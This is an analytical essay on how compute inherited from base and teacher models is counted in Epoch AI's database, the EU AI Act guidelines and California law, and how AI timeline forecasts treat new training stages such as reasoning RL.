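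Language models might also speed up the search for a method to replace them by running experiments and writing the code. Byrnes expects them to help about as much as other research software does. Others expect them to find the new method with almost no help. If they did, the carry-over ratio would still be zero because it doesn't count know-how, even though the compute used to produce those models would have made the method arrive sooner.

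## How inherited compute is counted in databases and laws

A model's training compute figure depends on which earlier stages it includes. This hardly mattered while post-training used very little compute. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper on using compute in regulation, Heim and Koessler (2024) argued for leaving fine-tuning out of the count, partly because it uses little compute. They noted one exception, a small robotics model called Swift, whose fine-tuning took about twice as much compute as its pretraining. They also argued that scaling laws describe only pretraining, and that many developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly, which makes the total impractical to measure.

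Since then, reinforcement learning (RL) has grown to rival pretraining in compute, and companies such as Cursor have built products on base models that others trained. Two correct figures for the same model's training compute can now differ several hundredfold.

### Four conventions

1. Count the last stage only. This gives M, the compute a developer needs if she already has the base.
2. Count all the stages, including the base. This gives B + M, the compute a newcomer would need to repeat the training from random weights.
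3. Divide the base's compute among all the models that developers have built on it. This gives the share of the world's compute that each product accounts for. Adding up the products then gives the total that developers really used, with no base counted twice.
4. Count all the stages and add the compute of any teacher model. This gives the compute that contributed to the model's abilities by any route.

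The training compute counted for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra varies widely depending on which earlier training is included. The 253-billion-weight model descends from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia's reinforcement learning took about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP if the chips ran at 30% of their peak. The model also trained on solutions from R1, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, nearly all of it to pretrain R1's base model.

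| Convention | Llama-Nemotron Ultra (FLOP) | Multiple of the smallest |
|---|---|---|
| Last stage only | 1.5 × 10²³ | 1 |
| Base shared among ten models | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 28 |
| Base included | 4.0 × 10²⁵ | 270 |
| Base and teacher included | 4.3 × 10²⁵ | 290 |

No row includes the supervised training on R1's solutions, because Epoch AI gives no figure for it.

The count of ten models in the second row is invented. With a hundred models, the shared figure would be 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP. It falls every time somebody builds another model on Llama, so a developer can't know it on the day of release. The figure would also mislead forecasters about how much compute an ability requires, because nobody can train a tenth of a base model.

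Here the teacher adds only about 7%, because R1's base model took much less compute to train than Llama. For a small student with a frontier teacher, such as Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, the teacher could account for most of the total. OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute it used to train that model's teacher, o3-mini, so nobody outside the company can calculate the total.

The fourth convention also needs a stopping point, because a teacher model can have teachers of its own. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes tracing every computation that could have changed a model's output, back through any earlier models, until a human has significantly changed the input. For Llama-Nemotron Ultra, this means tracing back to R1 and then to the web pages used to pretrain R1's base model, some of which contained answers from OpenAI's models. If GPT-4 wrote those answers, including its 2 × 10²⁵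 FLOP would raise the total by almost half.

### Epoch AI's database

Many forecasters get their compute figures from Epoch AI's database of AI models. According to *Estimation*, part of Epoch AI's documentation, a fine-tuned model's training compute includes the pretraining of its base model. The database gives the fine-tuning compute in a separate column but has no column for a teacher model's compute.

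The separate column for fine-tuning compute is mostly empty. Of the 3,731 models in the database, 709 have a base model listed, but only 260 have a figure for fine-tuning compute, according to Epoch AI. Subtracting the base model's compute from the total would not give a reliable M for the others, because the errors are too large. Epoch AI labels an estimate "confident" if the true value is probably within a factor of three. If Llama's figure has that margin, its true compute could be from 1.3 × 10²⁵ to 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that uncertainty is far larger than the compute Nvidia used for RL.

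The database counts a base model's compute toward a fine-tuned model's total but leaves out the base model's training time. Dividing a fine-tuned model's compute by its training time therefore gives an impossibly high speed. The database also labels a model "frontier" if it was among the top five by training compute when it came out. Read literally, that rule would let a developer download the world's largest model, train it briefly, and have a frontier model.

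### How the European Union counts

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model is among the most advanced, and so poses "systemic risk", if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Its provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which compute counts toward the total. They aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

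| Activity | Does the Commission count it? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and later training of the weights | Yes |
| Earlier training of weights taken from another model | Yes |
| Writing private synthetic data, including discarded answers | Yes |
| Writing synthetic data that is publicly available | No |
| Training a teacher model | No |
| Training a reward model | No |
| Evaluations and safety testing | No |
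| Experiments that only taught the researchers something | No |

This is the second convention with a small part of the fourth. If a teacher model writes 100 answers and the developer keeps 10, the developer must count the compute used to generate all 100, but not the compute used to train the teacher. The counted part is tiny. Suppose R1 wrote 8.3 billion tokens for a student, as many as o3-mini wrote for Phi-4-reasoning. At 2 FLOP per active weight per token, generating them would take 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about a five-thousandth of the compute used to pretrain R1's base model. The developer could exclude even that by publishing the data.

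The Commission also treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of its main pretraining run as further development of the same model. If SemiAnalysis is right that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series share a base, they would be one model under this rule. A provider whose model starts below the threshold has to keep counting compute, because later training can push the total above it. If pretraining used 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, RL using 1% as much would leave the total below the threshold, but RL using the same amount would bring it to 1.2 × 10²⁵.

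Providers report their compute to two significant figures, and the Commission accepts estimates within 30%. If Meta had done Nvidia's RL itself, the reported total would still have been 4.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

### The one-third rule

A company that modifies somebody else's model usually doesn't take on the original provider's duties. Under the Commission's indicative test, it does if the modification used more than a third as much compute as the original model's training. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. A company over the limit has to document only its own changes. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new one does too, and the company must notify the Commission and assess the risks.

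Nvidia used about 1/90 of the compute the limit allows. It could have added up to 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to Llama without passing the limit, although a new model trained with that much compute would be presumed to have systemic risk. The Commission set the limit relative to the base model's training compute because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. As a result, the more compute went into training the base model, the more a modifier can add.

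Cursor is probably over the limit. It attributes 85% of Composer 2.5's compute to its own training, which would put it at 17 times the limit if the rest is Moonshot's pretraining. In 2025 the European Commission expected few modifications to qualify and called the test "primarily forward-looking". Its *General FAQ* still describes such cases as exceptional.

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

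The 10²⁵ threshold may change. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would exceed it in the coming months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite requests from experts and EU governments. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that an internal note had listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year.

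### California and the distillation loophole

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, also adds the compute of later training to that of the original run. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have set a second compute threshold for further training of a model it already covered. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) see the appeal of a second threshold, because modest further training can change a capable model substantially.

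They also want regulators to count the compute used to train teacher models. Otherwise, a developer can train a strong model on a teacher's outputs with little compute and report only that amount, which they call the distillation loophole. They say the Commission's draft guidelines counted teachers' compute, but the final version does not. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted $6 million budget leaves out the compute for R1, although they say V3 learned partly from R1. R1 started from V3's own base, so adding the two totals would count that base twice, and a regulator who adopted their rule would have to list each computation only once.

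Casper and colleagues would exempt freely available models and data, because records of how they were made are often poor and every developer has access to them anyway. Llama and R1 are both free to download, so although the rule is meant to count everything upstream, the total for Llama-Nemotron Ultra would include only Nvidia's own work, close to the result of the first convention. They suggest that a developer should still count anything it released itself in, for example, the previous six months, so that developers don't release a base model just to exclude its compute.

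### Why FLOP compare poorly across stages

Every cumulative count adds pretraining FLOP to RL FLOP, but chips perform the two at very different rates. This is partly because RL has to wait for the longest answers to finish, as with R1-Zero, and partly because of memory.

A chip has to fetch each weight from memory before using it. Nvidia's H200, a close relative of the H100, can fetch about 4.8 × 10¹² bytes a second and perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP. In the time it takes to fetch one two-byte weight, it could do about 400 operations, but processing a token uses the weight for only two. To run at full speed, the chip has to use each weight on about 200 tokens at once. This is easy in pretraining, but in RL the model generates answers token by token, so the chip would have to work on about 200 answers in parallel. For a mixture of experts like DeepSeek's, where each token uses about one weight in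 18, it would have to work on nearly 4,000. Each unfinished answer also takes up memory, which limits how many a chip can handle.

The Commission lets providers either count operations or estimate them from chip time, by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and utilisation (the share of peak speed they achieve). The chip-time estimate can be far too high if the assumed utilisation is too high. For R1-Zero, assuming the 30% utilisation typical of pretraining gives 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, about 27 times the figure from counting operations. A provider can measure its own utilisation, but outsiders usually have to guess. Only 63 of the models in Epoch AI's database have a utilisation figure for training.

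The figure for Llama-Nemotron Ultra has the same weakness. If Nvidia's chips ran at only 1% of their peak speed, as DeepSeek's did, the model's RL took 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the gap between the first two conventions grows from 270-fold to 8,000-fold. Nvidia also generated answers in an 8-bit number format, which the H100 processes about twice as fast as the usual 16-bit one. Epoch AI and the Commission count 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally, so by their count the same chip-hours could contain up to twice as many FLOP.

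Whether Cursor exceeds the one-third limit could depend on chip utilisation. If Cursor's 85% figure is a share of chip time, and its RL ran 23 times less efficiently than pretraining, the later stages used a quarter as many FLOP as the base. That is an extreme case, because some of Cursor's additional training was continued pretraining, which runs efficiently.

Nearly all of these totals leave out failed and exploratory runs. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times as much compute as its final training run, with a median of 2.2. The developers of OPT-175B, an open model from Meta, put their total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run. At the median ratio, developing Llama 3.1 405B would have taken a further 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP beyond its final run, about 15 times as much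 as Nvidia's RL and the pretraining of R1's base combined. Reasoning RL may need even more exploration, because developers are still finding out which problems and reward models work.

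## Inherited compute in models that forecast AI timelines

AI timeline forecasters rarely model inherited compute separately. Most multiply training compute by the efficiency of the training method to get effective compute, then estimate when it will be large enough for a given ability. They count a new stage such as reasoning RL as a more efficient method, which implicitly assumes that the base model's compute carries over in full.

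### Effective compute

As Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains, researchers often define effective compute as

E = A × C

where C is training compute in FLOP and A is the gain in efficiency since a reference date. If a developer today needs only a ninth of the compute that the same ability took two years ago, A is 9, and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP counts as 9 × 10²⁷ at the old efficiency. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* puts the recent growth of effective training compute at about tenfold a year.

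Better pretraining algorithms fit this definition directly because they produce the same model with less compute, but post-training fits less easily because it improves a model that already exists. Forecasters therefore estimate how much more pretraining would have produced the same improvement, and call this the compute-equivalent gain. Davidson and colleagues applied this idea to post-training techniques in 2023.

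Epoch AI later calculated the gain for early reasoning models. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the test scores of ordinary OpenAI models against their pretraining compute, and found the compute at which the curve reached a reasoning model's score. It then divided that figure by the compute of the reasoning model's presumed base. If the curve is

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b·log₁₀ C))

then the gain is 10^((z₁ − z₀)/b), where z₀ and z₁ are the values of log(score / (1 − score)) before and after reasoning training. Suppose b is 1, the base scores 50% and the reasoning model scores 73%. Then z rises from 0 to 1, and the gain is tenfold.

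For o1 and GPT-4o, Epoch AI got a gain of about 9 on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, but the gain depends heavily on the test. For one version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the gain on mock AIME problems was four times the gain on GPQA. Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks, and little on GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken. A tenfold multiplier may therefore suit a forecast about mathematics but be far too high for one about recognising places.

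The calculation also ignores improvements to pretraining between one ordinary model and the next. This makes extra compute look more useful than it was, so the estimated gain may be too small. There may also be too little text for the equivalent pretraining run.

### What the multiplication assumes

A forecaster who multiplies A by 10 for reasoning RL assumes that the stage increases every base model's effective compute by the same factor. The stage would then be worth an extra 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP for a base model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, and an extra 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP for one trained with 10²⁸. If the stage were instead worth a fixed 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it would increase the larger model's effective compute by only 9%.

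The chess experiments give some support to multiplication, while the transfer gap in Barnett's fits counts against it. Both results come from small models.

The multiplier also omits the compute that the new stage uses. This mattered little when reasoning training added less than 20% to the base model's compute. If RL uses as much compute as pretraining, a developer who gets a tenfold gain has used twice the base model's compute to match a base model trained with ten times as much, so the net gain is fivefold.

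After a reset, the formula is misleading because A describes the efficiency of a method that developers have abandoned. The forecaster has to estimate a new requirement, as Owen did.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used the human brain as a guide to how much compute transformative AI would need, meaning AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution. Her main formula is

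training FLOP = F × H × K·Pᵅ

F is the compute the model uses to do what a person would do or think in one second. H, the effective horizon, is how many of these seconds the model must run to produce one useful data point for training. K·Pᵅ is the number of data points a model with P weights needs.

Cotra's smaller example is a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumes 10¹¹ FLOP a second, 3 billion weights and a horizon of one hour. With K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, training takes 3,600 × 10¹¹ × 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8, or about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is also Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute.

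For transformative AI, she assumed about 10¹⁶ FLOP a second and 3 × 10¹⁴ weights. This gave a median training requirement of about 10³¹ FLOP for horizons of around half a minute and 10³⁸ for around a year. She called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty, and she also accounted for carry-over through it.

She set out three views of how pretraining and later training might combine. In the first, predicting the next token gives the model nearly everything it needs, so only a little fine-tuning is left to do and the compute requirement stays close to the short-horizon figure.

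In the second, some abilities, above all learning new skills efficiently, have to come from long tasks. If 1% of the data points must last a year each and the others a second, the average horizon is more than three and a half days, and training takes about 300,000 times as much compute as with one-second data points alone.

In the third view, skills carry over partly from each timescale to the next. Cotra gives a fraction q of the data to the shortest timescale, the same fraction of what remains to the next, and so on. The average horizon is about 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and about 4.4 years if q is 0.2. The requirement can therefore change more than 100,000-fold depending on how well short tasks prepare a model for long ones.

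Reasoning RL at first seemed to fit the first view better than the second because it used so little compute, but its share of compute has since risen sharply. In 2020, Cotra sketched a similar sequence for customer service, with pretraining on web text, fine-tuning on call transcripts and then RL on people's ratings. She expected the horizon to be short because much of what the model had to learn was how to write sensible English.

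Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* explains that this requirement applied to the machine learning architectures available in 2020. Cotra projected chip prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency to find the year when effective compute would reach the requirement. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives the report's median as 2050.

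Her main evidence on efficiency was a study that found the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved about every 16 months, or improved about 1.7-fold a year. She assumed slower progress because she thought narrow tests with clear scores were easier to optimise for than transformative AI would be. By 2026, a forecaster could represent a stage such as reasoning RL in her model as either a shorter horizon or higher algorithmic efficiency, and doing both would count it twice.

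### Davidson's takeoff model

Tom Davidson's 2023 model started from the same kind of compute requirement and added a feedback loop in which AI helps improve AI. According to the AI Futures Project, the model splits AI research into many tasks and uses an estimate of how much more effective compute AI needs to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. As AI automates more tasks, more research gets done and software improves faster.

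The part of the model that turns research into better software is a semi-endogenous growth model, a type economists use for technology in which each advance makes the next one harder. A common form is

growth rate of A = c · Rᵞ · A^−β

where R is research effort, c is a constant, γ measures how well extra effort translates into progress, and β measures how quickly progress gets harder. With γ and β both at 1, research effort has to double each time A doubles, just to keep A growing at the same rate. AI that does research raises R, so A can grow faster without more human researchers.

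This model multiplies training compute by software efficiency, A, as Cotra's does, so reasoning RL would appear as a rise in A that applies to all the training compute, old and new. Compute that developers spent on today's models also raises R, because those models do research that makes the next ones better. That benefit remains even if none of the old compute counts directly toward training with a new method.

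### Epoch AI's Direct Approach

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, from 2023, relies on measurement instead of a comparison with the brain. It estimates how much pretraining a model needs before a judge could not tell a long passage of its text from human writing.

Let D be the gap between the model's average penalty per token and the lowest average penalty any predictor could reach. An ideal judge gains an average of D units of evidence per token. To reach odds of 100 to 1, the judge needs ln 100, or about 4.6 units, which takes about 4.6/D tokens. If D is 0.01, that is about 460 tokens.

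Suppose a forecaster thinks that matching people on long research tasks requires 46,000 tokens of indistinguishable text. D then has to fall to 0.0001. If every tenfold rise in compute halves D, a hundredfold fall takes 6.6 factors of ten. (These numbers are invented, but real estimates work in the same way, with a curve fitted to pretraining runs.)

The compute requirement covers only pretraining, so the base model must have the whole ability without further training. The curve excludes reasoning RL because RL doesn't aim to predict human text better. A forecaster can count RL as a gain in efficiency or treat the requirement as an upper limit, since a developer who combines pretraining with another stage may reach the same ability with far less compute. Treating it as an upper limit is safer because that requires no assumption about how the stages combine.

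### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project based its forecast on trends in measured ability instead of on the brain. In December 2025, it used measurements of AI models' time horizons by METR, a research organisation. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The forecasters extrapolated the trend in time horizons to estimate the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. Later stages of the forecasting model cover the automation of research judgement and the growth of ability after that.

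Forecasters estimate the compute requirement from models that had already been through pretraining and post-training, so it includes the base model's compute by default. They don't need to know how much each stage contributed, as long as the mix of stages keeps giving similar returns.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added two more ways to set the requirement. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, and the other extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. In a simple version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. For uplift minus 1 to grow from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives May 2028.

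This simple version does not use a compute figure, so a change of training method matters only if it changes the trend. The full model still uses effective compute and allows its growth rate to change. All three ways of setting the requirement gave similar dates. The forecasters found this somewhat encouraging, but they concede that they may have chosen their estimates to fit what they already believed.

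The published descriptions of these models include no separate term for changes in training method. A new method counts as a gain in software efficiency, like any other improvement. In December, Kokotajlo raised the possibility of adding a yearly probability that a new paradigm changes the slope of the trend, but he presented it as an open question.

The August update changed how the forecast applies software improvements to AI models. Previously, a better algorithm immediately raised the effective compute of the leading AI, as if developers could apply it to all past training without using more compute. The AI Futures Project now simulates the training run, because developers have to train a model with a new algorithm before the model benefits from it. This makes the forecast progress after full automation somewhat slower. The change partly accounts for the compute that developers must use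 again, but the update covers one leading run and doesn't separate improvements that need a new base model from those that need only more post-training.

The forecasters also use a single measure of ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which they model as rising by a fixed number of points for each tenfold increase in effective compute. They admit it is increasingly doubtful whether one figure for training compute can determine ability at all.

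### A toy forecast

A small example shows how much these assumptions matter. Suppose an ability needs 10²⁹ FLOP of pretraining with today's methods, and the largest run is 10²⁷ FLOP and grows fourfold a year. The compute arrives in log 100 / log 4, or 3.3 years. The example also assumes that:

- algorithms don't otherwise improve;
- a FLOP costs the same in every stage;
- developers can use any new method immediately;
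- the largest run can go entirely to whichever method the developer chooses.

| What the new stage does | Compute needed (FLOP) | Years |
|---|---|---|
| No new stage | 10²⁹ | 3.3 |
| Adds a requirement equal to pretraining, which the forecaster had missed | 2 × 10²⁹ | 3.8 |
| Makes the base worth ten times as much and costs 20% of the base | 1.2 × 10²⁸ | 1.8 |
| Makes the base worth ten times as much and costs as much as the base | 2 × 10²⁸ | 2.2 |
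| Replaces pretraining with a method that needs less | 10²⁸ | 1.7 |
| Replaces pretraining with a method that needs more | 10³¹ | 6.6 |

The forecast date is almost the same whether a new training method makes old compute more effective with little extra compute, or replaces the old method and needs less compute. Old compute carries over completely in the first case and not at all in the second, so a correct forecast of the date is only weak evidence of which one happened.

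The 6.6 years in the last row would rarely be the right forecast. If pretraining can reach the ability with 10²⁹ FLOP, developers will get there in 3.3 years and won't wait for the method that needs more compute. The longer wait applies only if the forecaster also concludes that pretraining can't reach the ability with any feasible amount of compute. She would then be revising her view of pretraining, and would use the new method's compute requirement only to estimate how long that method takes.

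Today's base model barely affects the first row. A developer who could continue training it instead of repeating its 10²⁷ FLOP would save 1% of the requirement and less than three days. Compute already spent matters much more when the ability is close, as it did for Ruth, whose base model accounted for a fifth of the total compute.

Adding algorithmic progress shortens every wait. If efficiency triples each year, effective compute grows 12-fold a year and the wait in the first row falls to 1.9 years. The estimate of efficiency growth can include the gain from the new stage without showing it separately. Suppose that over two years, ordinary progress doubles efficiency each year and reasoning RL adds a single tenfold gain. A forecaster who measures only the total sees a 40-fold rise, or 6.3-fold a year.

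If she extrapolates that rate, effective compute grows 25-fold a year and the remaining hundredfold increase takes 1.4 years. Without another gain of that size, effective compute grows eightfold a year and the increase takes 2.2 years. By using the faster rate, she implicitly assumes that somebody will find an improvement as valuable as reasoning RL every two years.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a change of method would make Cotra's estimate irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) summarises his argument. Nobody could have built an airplane in 1900, but people could by 1920, and a growth rate for algorithmic progress would not have captured the difference. If AI developers make a comparable advance, a compute requirement calculated for the old method would not help predict when powerful AI will arrive.

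Yudkowsky thought this made the date earlier. If deep learning worked only in the 2050s, many people would spend the decades before then looking for something better, and one of them would probably succeed. So AI would arrive before 2050 either because deep learning worked sooner than Cotra expected or because a new method replaced it. In the toy forecast, this means using the shortest wait among the available methods, which can't get longer when a method is added.

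Cotra's report allowed for breakthroughs that make an infeasible training run feasible, which it distinguished from steady gains in efficiency. But the chance of a breakthrough is much harder to estimate than a trend, and she wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model.

Forecasts based on effective compute can fail when the training method changes, even if effective compute is defined to cover new methods by counting a better model as having more compute. If no amount of compute spent on the old method could match the new one, A jumps to infinity, and years of steady growth in A could not have been used to predict the jump.

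Scott Alexander replies in the same article that the shift hasn't happened and that effective compute has continued to work as a measure since 2020. He finds only two breaks in the trends. The size of training runs began to grow faster around 2010, before Cotra's forecast, and time horizons began to grow faster around 2024, with reasoning models. He doesn't think the second break is the kind of insight Yudkowsky meant. He still credits Yudkowsky for arguing that timelines would be shorter than 2050, because deep learning seems to be producing results quickly.

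That reply is convincing about the past six years but weaker about the next six, because the people who proposed world models and learning from experience don't claim that their methods are ready. Reasoning RL also kept the base model's weights, so it was an easy case for a theory that treats new methods as multipliers.

The AI Futures Project defends the approach by citing its track record. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the brain's computing power to predict human-level AI in the late 2020s, which the group now considers reasonable. In 1988, Hans Moravec first predicted 2010, and he later changed this to 2040. These three are a small and probably favourable sample of forecasters, and the group does not claim that the method explains why they did well.

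Kokotajlo thinks current systems may lack two abilities, learning continually while they work and learning from small amounts of data. But he suspects that scaled-up versions could automate most AI research without them, and that new paradigms would follow soon after. On this view, the toy forecast would only need to estimate the compute required to automate AI research, which could be much less than the compute required for the final ability.

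### How the forecasts changed with reasoning models

The largest correction to the older models was to their growth rate for effective compute, and it had little to do with reasoning RL. Astral Codex Ten reports that John Crox checked Davidson's inputs against Epoch AI's data in 2025. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but the data showed 10.7-fold growth. Most of the difference came from algorithmic efficiency, which grew by 200% a year instead of the 30% they expected.

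GPT-3's training compute was roughly 12 factors of ten below Cotra's middle estimates. Closing that gap takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and about 12 years at 10.7-fold. When Crox reran Davidson's model with the new figures, the model's forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

Alexander traces the error to the image-classifier study, because efficiency improves more slowly on easy tasks than at the frontier. This explanation doesn't depend on a new training stage. Efficiency rose an estimated 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year, before any reasoning model existed, so Cotra's figure was too low even for pretraining.

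Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had criticised the model for treating efficiency as a fixed value instead of a range that changes over time. A range would also have better handled a sudden gain such as reasoning RL, though nobody had a good basis for choosing its width.

Reasoning RL raised a new question for forecasts that rely on time horizons, because the horizons grew faster from 2024. In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought the most likely cause was that companies had started to scale up RL rapidly. Like Ord, he argued that companies couldn't continue at that pace once RL made up most of training compute, so he expected growth to fall back towards its long-run average.

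With a steady exponential trend, Kokotajlo's settings gave an Automated Coder in 2034 at the older rate of growth, and in 2030 at the doubling time of about four months seen since 2024. A forecaster who is unsure whether RL produced a temporary or a lasting gain therefore has a four-year range from that question alone.

Yet the group's December revision went the other way, for a different reason. Its median date for full automation of coding was three to five years later than in the April 2025 model, mainly because of a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. Eli Lifland then put his own median a little later, partly because synthetic data might be harder to rely on than the model assumes.

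Some people argued that reasoning RL should have lengthened forecasts. *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* points out that many of them had expected AI soon because pretraining kept improving with scale. If GPT-4.5 showed that pretraining had stalled, they should give up much of that confidence, even if post-training continued to work. One reply is that pretraining only has to scale until it produces a base model good enough for RL to reach automated AI research. In the terms of the toy forecast, RL replaces a failing method in the first argument, while in the reply it multiplies a base that developers already have.

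In February 2026, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* reduced the AI Futures Model to a few parameters and reached similar conclusions. It named the measurement of algorithmic progress and the link between effective compute and automation as the two main uncertainties. Its estimates of the gain in software efficiency by 2035 ranged from 1,000-fold to 100-million-fold. If compute grows fourfold a year, the gap between those estimates equals more than eight years of growth, far more than the difference made by most disagreements about how to count one base model's compute.

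Forecast timelines became shorter during 2026. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Brendan Halstead noted a rumoured "pretraining overhang" that might produce faster-than-trend progress in 2026. If developers had put off training larger base models while they scaled RL, the forecasting model's inputs would not include the gains from returning to larger base models.

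The biggest change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they now all expected an AI that could replace human researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo, who had expected the fastest progress among them, had previously given this a 50% chance before 2029. The group attributed the change to a METR estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

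Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025. That period includes the first scale-up of reasoning RL, so the doubling comes on top of whatever that scale-up contributed. The forecasters attribute the doubling mainly to models doing research.

Outsiders can't check this fully, because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. Mowshowitz mentions that, from public models alone, one could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos with little change in the rate otherwise. METR's estimate rose when it included unreleased models, which makes a single jump less likely. A new base model could also produce such a jump, and no published figures separate its effect from that of AI research labour.

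The slowdown Kokotajlo expected hasn't appeared in these figures. RL may still have room to grow, larger base models may have made it more productive, or AI that speeds up research may have made up for its falling returns. A model with one figure for effective compute fits all three explanations equally well, but they have different implications for future progress. Developers must train a new base model each time they want another gain from a larger one, while AI that speeds up research could find a method that makes the larger base model unnecessary.
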